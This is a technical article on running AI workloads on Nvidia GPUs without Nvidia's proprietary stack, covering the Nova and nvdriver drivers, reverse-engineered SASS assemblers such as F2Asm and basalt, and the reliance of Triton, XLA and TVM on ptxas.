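### Vulkan and CUDA for language models

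llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, has separate backends for CUDA and Vulkan. It can therefore run on NVK, while a PyTorch training program for Nvidia GPUs normally needs CUDA. How much speed a user gives up by choosing Vulkan depends on which part of the work takes longest.

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, has 3.5 GB of weights, which the GPU must read once per token. At its rated memory bandwidth of 1,555 GB/s, an Nvidia A100 takes about 2.3 milliseconds to read them. That limits a single user to roughly 440 tokens per second under either Vulkan or CUDA.

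Reading the user's prompt is different, because the GPU can process all its tokens together and use each weight many times. A prompt of 512 tokens requires about

2 × 7 billion × 512 ≈ 7.2 trillion operations.

The A100's tensor cores can do 312 trillion half-precision operations per second, so they would need 23 milliseconds at best. Its ordinary single-precision units can do 19.5 trillion and would need about 370 milliseconds. The compiler matters a great deal here because it has to use the tensor cores and schedule loads from memory so that those cores are never idle.

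A Vulkan driver can therefore come close to CUDA's speed when generating text and still be much slower when processing long prompts. Training resembles prompt processing because it is mostly large matrix multiplications over many tokens at once. Even if NVK had all the software it lacks for training, its speed would depend on how well its compiler handles these multiplications, which is the hardest part of the compiler to get right.

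tinygrad uses NAK in another way, without Vulkan. Its Mesa backend expresses each GPU kernel directly in NIR and passes it to NAK. tinygrad's own user-mode driver then launches the resulting SASS. This combination needs neither libcuda nor Nvidia's compiler, so it removes the last piece of Nvidia's software above the kernel driver. The price is that tinygrad then relies on a compiler whose developers have worked mainly on graphics, while Nvidia has tuned ptxas for long compute loops for well over a decade.

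### How far Nova has got

Nova consists of two drivers, nova-core and nova-drm. According to the Linux kernel documentation, nova-core deals with the hardware and firmware, and other drivers build on it. These include nova-drm, which will serve ordinary programs, and a manager for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share a card.

Danilo Krummrich, then at Red Hat, submitted the first part of nova-core for Linux 6.15, as It's FOSS's *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15* reported in 2025. Nouveau was to remain available alongside Nova, partly for older GPUs. That May, Krummrich (2025) added a skeleton of nova-drm with three sample ioctls. One returned the size of the window through which the CPU can reach the GPU's memory. The other two created a dummy memory object and returned information about it.

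In June 2026, the pull request from Danilo Krummrich (2026) for Linux 7.2 extended Nova to the chips that matter most for AI: the GA100 (used in the A100), Hopper's GH100 and two Blackwell chips. Nova could already start the GSP on earlier generations, but Hopper and Blackwell start it through the security processor, so the developers wrote a second start-up path.

The same release added proper shutdown to Nova. Previously, users had to reset the GPU by hand before reloading the driver. Nvidia's Courbot (2026), who wrote much of the fix, explained that relying on a reset over the PCI bus was not practical. When Nova unloads, it now notifies the GSP firmware and runs the programs that return the chip to a clean state. It does the same if start-up fails halfway.

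Linux 7.3 cleaned up the start-up code, fixed faults on Hopper and Blackwell, and made Nova start the GSP with virtual GPUs enabled. The same release also gave programs access to the video decoder through Nouveau.

In October 2026 Dave Airlie merged a much larger set of Nova changes for Linux 7.4. The log of the Linux kernel (2026) lists a GPU memory allocator, code for the GPU's page tables, and code to handle interrupts and events from the GSP. nova-drm also gained a render node, a device file that lets a program use a GPU without permission to control the display. A program can use it to look up the GPU's name, architecture and amount of usable memory.

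To do any computing, a program would also need to allocate memory on the GPU, map it to addresses, obtain a channel and submit commands. Nova now has much of the code for the first two steps inside the kernel, but the 7.4 changes include no ioctl for submitting work. They include Rust code for fences, which a kernel driver uses to signal that a job has finished, but the developers left some fence operations for later. NVK can't move from Nouveau to Nova until Nova has an interface for submitting work.

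The developers have at least begun to design that interface. At the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, Courbot and Airlie were scheduled to lead a session on letting programs submit commands directly from user mode, as libcuda does. John Hubbard of Nvidia was scheduled to lead another on Vulkan compute, CUDA and Rusticl, Mesa's implementation of the OpenCL compute standard. If Nvidia adapted libcuda to work with Nova, CUDA programs could run on a driver that comes with Linux, but the workshop agenda does not commit Nvidia to doing this.

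### nvdriver keeps CUDA and replaces the kernel driver

libcuda expects Nvidia's kernel driver underneath it, so a user who needs CUDA can't switch to Nouveau or Nova. nvdriver gets round this by imitating nvidia.ko closely enough for libcuda to work unchanged. QuixiAI, the GitHub organisation of the developer Eric Hartford, released version 0.1 on 29 November 2026 and version 0.2 on 1 December. The developers used AI tools to reverse-engineer Nvidia's driver and wrote most of the replacement in Rust.

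nvdriver uses the user-mode libraries from one particular Nvidia release, 580.178.04, and takes its firmware from the same series. The developers list PyTorch, cuDNN, NCCL and llama.cpp among the software that runs on it, according to Linuxiac. nvdriver also lifts several of Nvidia's commercial limits on its cheaper cards.

The project aims to support nine generations of GPU, from Maxwell to Rubin, but for most of them it has only what it calls offline verification. InsiderLLM explains that the developers checked their Rust code against Nvidia's machine code in an emulator on a CPU. Such a test can show that the two programs behave alike, but not how a real GPU responds. InsiderLLM collected the first results from real cards, and Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, added two more a day later:

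| Card | Result by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tesla V100, SXM2 version | Works; most tests were on one server with eight GPUs |
| Tesla V100, PCIe version | Works at the normal memory clock; hangs and produces invalid numbers at the raised clock |
| RTX 3090 | CUDA ran in short tests; reads between GPUs froze one machine |
| RTX 4060 | CUDA ran in a short test |
| RTX 3050 Ti Laptop | CUDA ran in a short test |
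| RTX 3080 Laptop | The driver attaches, but the GPU's engines never start |
| Turing card with the TU117 chip | The GPU's firmware never starts |
| Tesla P100 | Start-up stops partway |
| CMP 90HX | Start-up fails |

These results are changing fast. On 1 December InsiderLLM listed the AD107, the chip in the RTX 4060, among those whose firmware would not start. Version 0.2 then came out, improving start-up on several GPU generations, and by the next day Langner had reported a working RTX 4060.

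nvdriver first succeeded on the V100, a Volta card. Volta cards have no GSP, and Nvidia's open modules don't support them, so nvdriver gives V100 owners an open kernel driver that Nvidia never offered. But its success on the V100 isn't evidence that it can manage the GSP on newer cards.

nvdriver makes the V100 faster by raising its memory clock from 877.5 MHz to 1,107 MHz by default. In the developers' own benchmark, memory bandwidth rose 26.8 per cent, from 821.85 GB/s with Nvidia's driver to 1,041.72 GB/s. Half-precision matrix multiplication gained 9.7 per cent, and llama.cpp processed prompts 12.3 per cent faster. Early headlines put the speedup at more than 20 per cent, but only memory bandwidth rose that much in these three tests.

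The arithmetic bears this out. The V100's memory bus is 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, wide and carries data twice per clock cycle. Its maximum bandwidth is therefore

512 × 2 × 877.5 million ≈ 899 GB/s

at the normal clock and about 1,134 GB/s at the raised one. Nvidia's driver reached 91.5 per cent of the first figure, and nvdriver reached 91.9 per cent of the second. In other words, the two drivers use the memory almost equally well. Langner likewise found that the lead in memory-heavy tests almost disappeared in the project's benchmarks at the normal clock. When llama.cpp was generating text rather than reading a prompt, nvdriver was about 3.5 per cent slower than Nvidia's driver.

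nvdriver's developers describe 1,107 MHz as a factory specification, but it is the specification of the V100S, a later product with the same GPU chip and faster memory. On an ordinary V100 it is an overclock, and one setting applies to every V100 in the machine. If the GPU reports a fault, nvdriver lowers the clock in steps, but by then the job has already failed. A user who only wants to try nvdriver can avoid this risk by setting the memory back to its normal speed, at which the PCIe card in the table ran stably.

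## Can Nvidia machine code be written without Nvidia's assembler?

Nvidia machine code can be written without Nvidia's assembler, even for its newest chips, but the tools that do this rely on knowledge extracted from Nvidia's own software. Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, accepts PTX, an intermediate language, but not SASS, the assembly language for the machine code itself. Nvidia ships disassemblers, such as cuobjdump, that turn machine code into readable text (NVIDIA, *CUDA Binary Utilities*). Gai (2026) notes in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* that Nvidia offers no public tool for turning that text back into machine code on its recent data-centre GPUs.

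Outsiders have had to work out how each line of SASS becomes a pattern of bits and how to set the timing information that every instruction carries. The GPU doesn't check this information, so a program can give wrong answers even when the assembler gets every operation and register right.

### What the 128 bits contain

Every SASS instruction since Volta is 128 bits long. In *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019), Jia, Maggioni and colleagues worked out the layout by disassembling Nvidia's libraries and code of their own. The operation and its operands take up 105 bits, 14 of which appeared to be unused. The other 23 bits are the control code, which consists of two zero bits and six fields. *SAGE* (2022) reports the same six fields on Ampere.

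The fields control how the GPU issues instructions from a warp, a group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together. The table's bit positions come from *basalt* (Patel, 2026), a set of tools for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards. The last column decodes one matrix instruction that Gai found in Nvidia's cuDNN library.

| Field | Bits | Function | Value in the cuDNN instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
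| Stall count | 105–108 | Cycles before the warp can issue its next instruction | 1 |
| Yield bit | 109 | Whether the scheduler should turn to another warp | 1 |
| Write scoreboard | 110–112 | Counter that shows when the result is ready | 7, meaning none |
| Read scoreboard | 113–115 | Counter that shows when the instruction has read its inputs | 7, meaning none |
| Wait mask | 116–121 | Counters that must be at zero before this instruction issues | Counters 2 and 3 |
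| Reuse flags | 122–125 | Inputs to keep in a small cache for later instructions | First input |

The stall count works for arithmetic, which always takes the same number of cycles. A load from memory may take 30 cycles or several hundred, so the compiler can't know the right count and uses a counter called a scoreboard instead. Each warp has six of these counters, according to *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (Huerta and Cruz, 2025). A load raises one when it issues and lowers it when the data arrives, and any instruction that needs the data waits until the counter is at zero. The read scoreboard falls earlier, as soon as the instruction has read its input registers, because other instructions can then safely overwrite them.

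The counter goes up one cycle after the load issues, so if the next instruction needs the data, the load must also have a stall count of 2. With a stall count of 1, the next instruction would go ahead too early because the counter would still be at zero.

Researchers describe the yield bit differently. Jia and colleagues found that the scheduler tends to stay with the current warp when the bit is 1 and to switch when it is 0, which takes an extra cycle and cancels the reuse flags. Huerta and Cruz say that a yield stops the warp from issuing in the next cycle even if no other warp is ready.

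Nvidia's Fermi chips scheduled instructions in hardware. With Kepler, the next generation, Nvidia moved much of this work to the compiler, which saved silicon and power. Kepler code had one scheduling control word for every seven instructions, and Maxwell and Pascal code had one for every three. AMD left more of the work to hardware. Its compilers insert explicit waits for memory, but the hardware still prevents conflicts between arithmetic instructions.

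### A wrong answer without an error

Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, explain the stall count with an addition followed by an instruction that copies its result. Such a pair could look like this:

`FADD R1, R2, R3`
`MOV R4, R1`

Suppose R2 contains 2, R3 contains 3 and R1 still contains 10 from an earlier calculation. Adding R2 and R3 into R1 takes four cycles. If the addition's stall count is 4, the instruction that copies R1 to R4 issues four cycles later and puts 5 in R4. If the stall count is 1, the copy issues after one cycle, before the sum reaches R1, and puts the old value, 10, in R4. The GPU reports no fault, and the program continues with the wrong number.

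Huerta and Cruz confirmed on real hardware that a wrong stall count makes the result wrong. Patel then tried different stall counts on an RTX 5070 Ti:

| Stall count | Answer | Cycles per instruction, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 36.9 |
| 1 | Wrong | 4.9 |
| 2 | Wrong | 4.9 |
| 3 | Wrong | 5.9 |
| 4 | Right | 6.9 |
| 8 | Right | 10.9 |
| 15 | Right | 18.0 |

The three fastest settings all give wrong answers. A programmer who tunes code by timing alone would choose one of them. In a neural network, the mistake might only make training slightly worse, which is much harder to notice than a crash.

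A stall count of 0 is a special case that makes the GPU wait for all outstanding results. ptxas fills the whole control code with zeros when the programmer turns optimisation off. An independent assembler could do the same and produce correct programs, but in this test each instruction took more than five times as long as with the correct count of 4.

### Decoding by hand

The first independent assemblers each covered one or two generations of chips. Hou Yunqing wrote AsFermi for Fermi, Xiuxia Zhang wrote KeplerAs for Kepler, and Scott Gray wrote MaxAs for Maxwell and Pascal. Gray worked out the encoding rules by hand. MaxAs set control codes automatically on Maxwell. Gray tested it by disassembling and reassembling one of Nvidia's cuBLAS libraries without errors.

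In *Optimizing Batched Winograd Convolution on GPUs*, Yan, Wang and Chu (2020) presented TuringAs, the first public assembler for Volta and Turing. They wanted to control the yield bit and to use an instruction that packs several true-or-false values into one register, which neither CUDA C++ nor PTX exposes. Nvidia's compiler and cuDNN appeared to make the warp yield every seven or eight arithmetic instructions. Removing these yields made their kernel's main loop about 10 per cent faster.

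TuringAs is only about 1,400 lines of Python because its developers encoded just the instructions they needed for linear algebra. It still lacks conversions between number types, sines and cosines, texture operations and some jumps, according to Yan's page for the project. Someone has to work out each missing instruction by hand, and Nvidia changes the encoding in most major generations.

A developer who goes by cloudcores automated part of this work in 2019 with *CuAssembler*, which supports chips from Pascal to Ampere. For each kind of instruction, it collects many examples, each with its text and its machine code, and solves a system of linear equations to find how the operands contribute to the code. A user can then change the text of a compiled GPU kernel and convert it back to machine code. But CuAssembler needs a binary from Nvidia's tools as a starting point and leaves the control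 codes to the user. It also doesn't support Hopper, so Han and Talbot had to add the instructions they needed for their tests on an H100.

### Automatic decoding

*Decoding CUDA Binary* (Hayes, Hua and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that generates assemblers. The generator takes programs compiled by Nvidia's compiler, uses cuobjdump to pair each instruction's text with its bits, and then looks for bits that always correspond to a given part of the text.

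In one example, the first operand of a multiply-add instruction was R9, and the number 9 appeared at three places in the machine code. In a second multiply-add, the first operand was R5, and only one of those three places contained a 5. The program could therefore determine that the register number occupied eight bits starting at bit 2.

Compiled programs don't contain every combination of operands and options, so the researchers also changed the machine code one bit at a time and disassembled the results. If flipping a bit turns R4 into R5, that bit belongs to the register number. Once the tool has enough examples, it generates an assembler in C++. Hayes and colleagues used this method on four GPU generations, from Fermi to Pascal, and their assemblers reproduced every program they tried.

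### Descriptions inside Nvidia's disassembler

A disassembler needs a description of the instruction set to print machine code as text. The DocumentSASS project captured this description from nvdisasm, which unpacks it while processing a file. The description is written in Nvidia's internal Shader Instruction Description Language and lists each instruction's operands, its allowed options and the position of each part in the instruction's 128 bits.

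The raw text is hard to use. For example, Ma and He (2026) found in *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* that the bits for a multiply-add's rounding mode are in a slot named "stride". They converted the descriptions into a consistent format and built their own disassembler from it. On 3.78 million instructions from four generations of chips, its output matched nvdisasm's on every instruction name and every field they could compare.

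One description of data-centre Blackwell chips contains 975 forms of instruction, but the compiled programs in the accompanying test used only 354. Many of the others are graphics instructions that Nvidia's CUDA compiler never produces, so a tool that learns only from compiled CUDA programs would miss them.

Agreement with nvdisasm does not prove that the hardware will accept an instruction. In *EoSS*, Avalos and Rogers test whether it does. Their framework also takes its specifications from data inside Nvidia's tools, but it then generates instructions, patches them into a compiled program and runs them on a GPU. It covers seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, with between 443 and 1,239 kinds of executable instruction on each, including ray-tracing instructions and others that a programmer can't reach through PTX.

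### F2Asm

Gai returned to learning from examples, this time with a method that can determine whether the examples are sufficient. The resulting assembler, F2Asm, assumes that encoding is an affine map over F₂, a number system with only 0 and 1. Addition in F₂ is XOR, so 1 + 1 = 0, and multiplication is AND.

F2Asm writes an instruction's operands as a row of bits, φ, that begins with a constant 1. It looks for a grid of bits, W, that satisfies

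y = φW,

where y is the instruction's 128-bit word without the scheduling fields. In other words, the word is the XOR of those rows of W that line up with the 1s in φ. The assumption is plausible because encoding an operand is largely a matter of copying its bits to fixed positions.

Suppose F2Asm has seen three multiply-add instructions that differ only in the register that receives the result, which is R0, R1 or R2. The table shows the constant, the two lowest bits of the register number and, in hexadecimal, the last 24 bits of each word. The first two of these six hexadecimal digits give the register, and the last four, 7223, identify the operation.

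| Result register | Constant | Bit 1 | Bit 0 | End of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 007223 |
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 017223 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 027223 |
| XOR of all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 037223 |

The last row has the constant and register bits of R3, so its word must be the word for R3. F2Asm can therefore encode the instruction with R3 without an example of it. It can't yet do the same for R4, because 4 is 100 in binary and none of the three examples has a 1 in that position. It reports such instructions as unsupported and produces no code for them. One example with R4 would also let it encode R5, R6 and R7. Since a register number has eight bits, nine well-chosen examples are enough for all 255 ordinary registers.

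F2Asm finds these relationships by Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations. For each new example, it uses XOR to remove everything already covered by the stored examples. If some operand bits are left, the example contains new information, so F2Asm stores the remainder. If nothing is left of the operands or the word, it discards the example as redundant. If only part of the word is left, two examples contradict each other. This process reduced about 213 million examples to 155,140 stored rows. F2Asm keeps separate maps for different operations, operand types and options.

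The search for contradictions also tests whether encoding is affine. Gai at first found 5,830 contradictions in 25 million Blackwell examples. They came from how nvdisasm prints certain numbers, registers and addresses, and disappeared once Gai corrected for this. nvdisasm also omits some details, such as an option of one synchronisation instruction on Rubin, so F2Asm has to recover that option from bit 18 of the original code.

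To test the finished assembler, Gai disassembled 3,225 compiled files, reassembled the text and compared the results with the originals. All 3.41 billion bytes of machine code matched. Of the files, 1,551 were for Hopper, 1,157 for data-centre Blackwell and 517 for Rubin. To Gai's knowledge, F2Asm was the first open-source assembler for Rubin.

F2Asm had learned from these same files, so the result shows that its rules are consistent and lose nothing, but not how well they cover new programs. Gai also tested the Rubin version on code from two libraries it had not seen. It could encode 81.5 per cent of the instructions from Nvidia's cuTile and 85.4 per cent of those from GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules. It could encode every instruction in only four of the 28 files, and it rebuilt those four exactly. After learning from another 1,504 independent examples, it could encode everything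 in the remaining files.

A user can therefore trust F2Asm's output more than its coverage. It may not support an instruction, but it does not guess.

### Encoding and scheduling

F2Asm encodes the control code the user supplies and does not choose one. Instructions can be encoded one at a time, but scheduling them depends on the whole program. A scheduler must account for which instructions use each other's results and how long each one takes, with only six scoreboards per warp.

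A safe instruction schedule can still be slow. Good compilers put independent instructions between a load and the first use of its data, so that the GPU can work while it waits. They also spread out the loads. Yan, Wang and Chu made the main loop of their GPU kernel up to 1.24 times as fast by leaving eight multiply-adds between loads, where cuDNN leaves two.

basalt includes an assembler, a scheduler and a checker, which reads the control codes in any compiled file and looks for waits that are too short. The assembler takes the same cautious approach as F2Asm. It reproduced 87.5 per cent of 5.2 million instructions from Nvidia's libraries, refused the others and got none wrong.

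The checker was harder to get right. When Patel first ran it on Nvidia's own libraries, it reported 6,593 errors in 250 GPU kernels, all caused by mistakes in basalt's model of the hardware. After 13 corrections, it found no errors in 2,762 of Nvidia's kernels, which contain about 10 million dependencies between instructions. Patel also shortened one wait in each of 233 working kernels. The checker flagged 79 of them as unsafe, and those were the only ones that gave wrong answers on the card.

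The scheduler discards all of Nvidia's control codes and calculates new ones. It passed a test on seven GPU kernels that Patel had written by hand, but a test on more than 300 kernels exposed 41 faulty schedules. Some errors came from timing rules that Patel had not expected. For example, an instruction must wait 13 cycles for a newly computed true-or-false value that decides whether it runs, but only five for one that it uses as data. With such rules added, the scheduler's versions of all 439 kernels that Patel could compare gave exactly the same output as Nvidia's, but took about 5 per cent more issue cycles.

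This is good evidence that an outsider can schedule SASS correctly and almost as efficiently as Nvidia does. But basalt changes only the control codes and leaves the instructions in ptxas's order, so it keeps much of Nvidia's optimisation. Patel also took all the timings on one consumer card, and basalt does not support data-centre Blackwell chips, which use a different encoding. *CuAsmRL* (2025) measured four cycles for common integer operations, the same as on Volta and Turing, so those timings, at least, have been stable.

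### What the assemblers still need from Nvidia

F2Asm could derive Rubin's encoding only because Nvidia had already published compiled libraries for Rubin, in a preview of CUDA 13.4, and a disassembler that could read them. An outsider with a new chip but neither of these would have almost nothing to learn from.

Some knowledge of older chips carries over to newer ones. Jia and colleagues found that Turing kept Volta's encoding and added instructions, and Gai found that five versions of Blackwell share one encoding. But three operations that appear in neither the Hopper nor the Blackwell examples make up 8 per cent of the instructions in the Rubin libraries, so an assembler without them would be of little use for ordinary programs.

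NAK, the compiler in Mesa, also depends on Nvidia for timing. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* says that Red Hat has documents from Nvidia on how long instructions take. They are under a non-disclosure agreement, so a developer who needs a missing figure has to ask one of two named people. NAK's developers also check their encodings against nvdisasm.

An assembler will keep working on chips whose encodings it already supports, but Nvidia could make the next generation much harder to decode by withdrawing its disassemblers or encrypting its libraries. Researchers could still run unknown bit patterns on the hardware and observe the effects, but they would have to work out what each instruction does without Nvidia's disassembly to compare it with.

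## Why do Triton, XLA and TVM still rely on Nvidia's assembler?

Triton, XLA and TVM are open-source compilers that produce GPU kernels for neural networks. On Nvidia hardware they all generate PTX, or CUDA C++ that becomes PTX, and then depend on Nvidia's software to turn the PTX into SASS. An independent assembler such as F2Asm can't take over this step, because it only encodes SASS that someone has already written. ptxas, which Nvidia also calls an assembler, is an optimising compiler that chooses the SASS instructions, orders them and assigns their registers.

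### From Python to PTX

Triton, from OpenAI, lets programmers write GPU kernels in Python and describe operations on whole blocks of data instead of single threads. PyTorch followed a small Triton program through the compiler on a Tesla V100. The program adds two lists of 98,432 numbers in blocks of 1,024, which takes 97 blocks. The last block has only 128 numbers, so the program uses a mask to avoid reading past the end of the lists.

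1. Triton reads the Python code and writes Triton IR, an intermediate language. The addition is still one operation on 1,024 numbers, and nothing in the code refers to a particular GPU.
2. Triton converts this to Triton GPU IR, which divides the block among threads. Here it uses four warps of 32 threads, and each thread takes four neighbouring numbers at a time. That covers 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 numbers, so each thread handles eight of the 1,024.
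3. Triton converts the result to LLVM IR, the intermediate language of LLVM, an open-source compiler project that many programming languages share. The code now describes what a single thread does.
4. LLVM writes PTX. One of its lines is `add.f32 %f17, %f1, %f9`, which adds a number from each list. The register numbers fit the layout from step 2: eight registers for each input, then the sums.
5. ptxas turns the PTX into SASS and packs it into a file called a cubin.

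Everything up to the PTX is open source, but ptxas, which assembles it, is closed. *OpenAI/Triton MLIR 迁移工作简介*, a Chinese introduction to Triton's compiler, describes the same handover from LLVM to ptxas. Triton's package includes a copy of ptxas, so many users never notice they depend on it.

### What ptxas adds

NVIDIA publishes both the PTX and the SASS for a similar addition compiled for a data-centre Blackwell chip. The table shows the main instructions in SASS order, without the set-up. The last three columns give the control codes, decoded using the bit positions from the previous section.

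| Purpose | PTX | SASS | Stall count | Raises | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load x | `ld.global.f32 %f1, [%rd8]` | `LDG.E R2, desc[UR4][R2.64]` | 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 1 |
| Load y | `ld.global.f32 %f2, [%rd9]` | `LDG.E R5, desc[UR4][R4.64]` | 1 | Counter 2 | – |
| Find the result's address | `add.s64 %rd10, %rd4, %rd7` | `IMAD.WIDE R6, R9, 0x4, R6` | 4 | – | Counter 0 |
| Add | `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2` | `FADD R9, R2, R5` | 5 | – | Counter 2 |
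| Store | `st.global.f32 [%rd10], %f3` | `STG.E desc[UR4][R6.64], R9` | 1 | – | – |

PTX has no limit on registers, so the compiler that wrote this code gave every value its own. It used seven 32-bit registers and ten 64-bit ones, which would fill 7 + 2 × 10 = 27 of the GPU's 32-bit registers. The SASS uses only nine, plus three uniform registers, which hold one value for a whole warp. ptxas reduced the count by reusing registers. For example, R9 holds the thread's number, then its position in the list, and finally the sum.

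ptxas also changed the order. In the PTX, the program finds the result's address after the addition. In the SASS it does so before, while the GPU is still waiting for x and y. Both loads raise counter 2, and the addition waits for that counter to return to zero. PTX has no equivalent of these counters or of the stall counts.

These choices affect one another. According to *Blackwell (SM 100–121)*, part of a reverse-engineered guide to ptxas, a streaming multiprocessor has 65,536 registers and can hold up to 64 warps, or 2,048 threads. All 2,048 fit if each thread uses 32 registers, but only 512 fit if each uses 128, which leaves the GPU fewer warps to run while one waits for memory. If the compiler allows too few registers, it has to spill values to memory, which also takes time. Loading data earlier hides more of the memory delay but ties up registers for longer.

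*Compilation Pipeline Overview*, from the same guide, describes how ptxas 13.0 handles this. The program has 159 phases, of which roughly 80 to 100 run at a normal optimisation level. It first tries to assign registers without spilling and retries with more spilling if that fails. It schedules instructions both before and after assigning registers. Encoding happens in a group of ten late phases, which also insert the waits between instructions, according to *Mercury Encoder Pipeline*. Someone who knew only the encoding could therefore replace only a small part of ptxas.

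The guide is based on the program's binary, not Nvidia's source code, and contains some misinterpretations. For example, it defines the "f" in chip names such as sm_100f as "feature-reduced", but Nvidia uses it for features that a family of chips shares. The guide's description of the program's general structure is more reliable than such details or its exact counts.

Nvidia's tuning tool CompileIQ, released with CUDA 13.3 in 2026, shows how much the hidden choices can affect speed. It searches for better settings for register assignment, scheduling and other steps without changing the GPU kernel's source, but does not show users what the settings mean. Nvidia reports that Meta gained up to 15 per cent on some Triton kernels, though in Nvidia's worked example the running time fell only from 0.777 to 0.770 milliseconds. The settings can also make the compiler hang or produce code that silently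 gives wrong answers, so Nvidia tells users to check every result against a known-good one.

### How XLA and TVM reach SASS

ptxas is only one form of Nvidia's PTX compiler. Nvidia also offers it as a library that other programs can build in, and NVIDIA includes a version in the driver that compiles PTX when an application loads it. NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* explains that the library lets an application compile early and save the result, and use newer PTX features than the installed driver may support.

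| Compiler | How it gets PTX | What turns PTX into SASS |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | LLVM | ptxas |
| XLA | LLVM, or Triton for some GPU kernels | ptxas, a linked Nvidia library or the driver |
| TVM | Nvidia's CUDA C++ compilers, or LLVM | ptxas, run by nvcc, or the driver |

XLA compiles programs written in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, and TensorFlow can use it too. TVM, an Apache project, compiles models for many kinds of hardware. For Nvidia GPUs, it usually generates CUDA C++ and passes that code to nvcc or to NVRTC, a library that compiles CUDA while a program runs.

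Without one of Nvidia's compilers, compilation stops at PTX. A program that replaces libcuda loses the usual way to reach the driver's compiler, but ptxas still works because it runs on the CPU and doesn't need a GPU.

More often the assembler is present but is the wrong version. *python312Packages.triton*, a fix for the Nix package collection, dealt with a copy of Triton that set its PTX version based on the CUDA version. With CUDA 12.6 it targeted PTX 8.6, but that release's ptxas supported only 8.5. TensorFlow once warned users of ptxas 8 that XLA's GPU kernels would probably fail to compile. Its source code also listed releases of ptxas 9 that miscalculated some memory addresses. TensorFlow's developers had to rely on Nvidia to fix these faults.

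Mosaic GPU, a tool for writing GPU kernels, used to run Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, as a separate program. This did not work reliably on every system, so JAX's *Use a custom pass to compile PTX to CUBIN* replaced it with XLA's existing code for choosing among Nvidia's compilers.

Newer projects have the same dependency. Modular, which makes the Mojo language and the MAX system for running models, built Nvidia's library into its products. Moving to the CUDA 13 version of the library ended support for GPUs older than Turing and drivers older than release 580, according to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*. Modular restored some of that support by letting users supply an older ptxas. LLVM's own code for producing Nvidia binaries also calls ptxas or the library.

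### Nvidia's tile-level compiler

CUDA 13.1, released in December 2025, introduced a second route to SASS. With CUDA Tile, programmers describe operations on blocks of data, much as they do in Triton. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) shows CUDA Tile's intermediate language, Tile IR, as a virtual instruction set alongside PTX. A closed program called tileiras compiles Tile IR to a cubin, or the driver can compile it when the application loads.

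Nvidia opened part of this system under the Apache licence. *CUDA Tile IR* lists the language definition, tools to read and write its binary form, Python bindings and conformance tests. The list doesn't include a code generator, and Nvidia doesn't accept outside contributions. Outsiders can therefore write a new language that compiles to Tile IR, but they still need Nvidia's compiler to run the result. cuTile.jl does this for Julia, and Nvidia confirms that its compiler, tileiras, still produces the machine code.

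Triton can also use Tile IR through a separate project, which was at an early stage when NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* described it. Users build it from source and set ENABLE_TILE=1. At first it worked only on Blackwell, though NVIDIA says CUDA 13.3 has since extended CUDA Tile itself to Hopper. The project lacked some Triton operations, and programs that calculate a separate address for every number ran slowly. NVIDIA advised programmers to describe the shape of the whole block instead, so the compiler could use the GPU's hardware for moving blocks.

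Compiling through Tile IR makes Triton more dependent on Nvidia than compiling through PTX. With PTX, Triton's open code splits the addition among four warps and assigns each thread four numbers at a time. With Tile IR, Triton passes on the operation on 1,024 numbers, and Nvidia's closed compiler, tileiras, divides it among threads. An independent replacement for tileiras would have to do this division in addition to everything ptxas does.

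### A new container for Blackwell code

Nvidia has also changed how it packages compiled code. A traditional cubin contains finished SASS for one kind of chip. For Blackwell, ptxas 13.0 defaults to a format called Capsule Mercury. According to *Capsule Mercury & Finalization*, a file in this format also records the compiler's settings and includes instructions for patching the code, so that the driver or a linker can finish it later. In the most permissive mode, Nvidia's software can adapt code compiled for a data-centre Blackwell chip to run on a consumer one.

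If the file no longer contained complete SASS, an independent driver would have to finish the code itself. The reverse-engineered accounts disagree on whether the SASS is complete. *Capsule Mercury Format* reports only a stub and says that the driver must rebuild the rest, while *Capsule Mercury & Finalization* finds the full instructions for the original target. Gai's tests of F2Asm favour the second account, at least for Nvidia's published libraries, since the Blackwell files that Gai used contained complete machine code. ptxas 13.0 also has an option to produce plain SASS, so a developer who compiles from PTX can avoid the new format for now.

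### AMD's open code generator

AMD's equivalent of ptxas is part of LLVM, and anyone can read or change it. Triton follows the same steps for AMD GPUs as for Nvidia GPUs until it produces LLVM IR. LLVM then chooses the machine instructions, assigns registers, orders the instructions and writes the final bytes.

In the addition example, LLVM has to make the GPU wait for x and y before adding them. On many AMD chips it does this with the `s_waitcnt` instruction, which has much the same purpose as counter 2 in the Nvidia code. The LLVM code that inserts these waits is public, so a developer who finds a missing one can correct it and rebuild Triton the same day. With ptxas, the developer can only report the fault and look for a version that works.

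### Could an open back end serve Triton?

NAK, the Mesa compiler that tinygrad can already use, is the most obvious candidate to replace ptxas. But NAK compiles NIR, which Triton doesn't generate as tinygrad does, so someone would have to write a translator from one of Triton's intermediate languages to NIR.

Triton also inserts fragments of PTX into its LLVM IR. In PyTorch's example, it does this even to load the inputs and store the sums. NAK can't read PTX, so the translator would have to replace every fragment.

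Matrix multiplication would be harder still. NAK's tensor-core support would cover some Triton programs on consumer cards, but data-centre Blackwell chips have a newer set of matrix instructions, with a separate memory for the tensor cores. The ptxas code that handles the main instruction in this set takes up 90 KB, more than the code for any other single instruction.

No Triton back end based on NAK is in common use, so there is no established comparison between the speed of its compiled code and that of code from ptxas. As with Vulkan and CUDA, the gap would probably be small for programs limited by memory bandwidth and larger for matrix multiplication. The addition example is limited by bandwidth because it moves 12 bytes for every sum.

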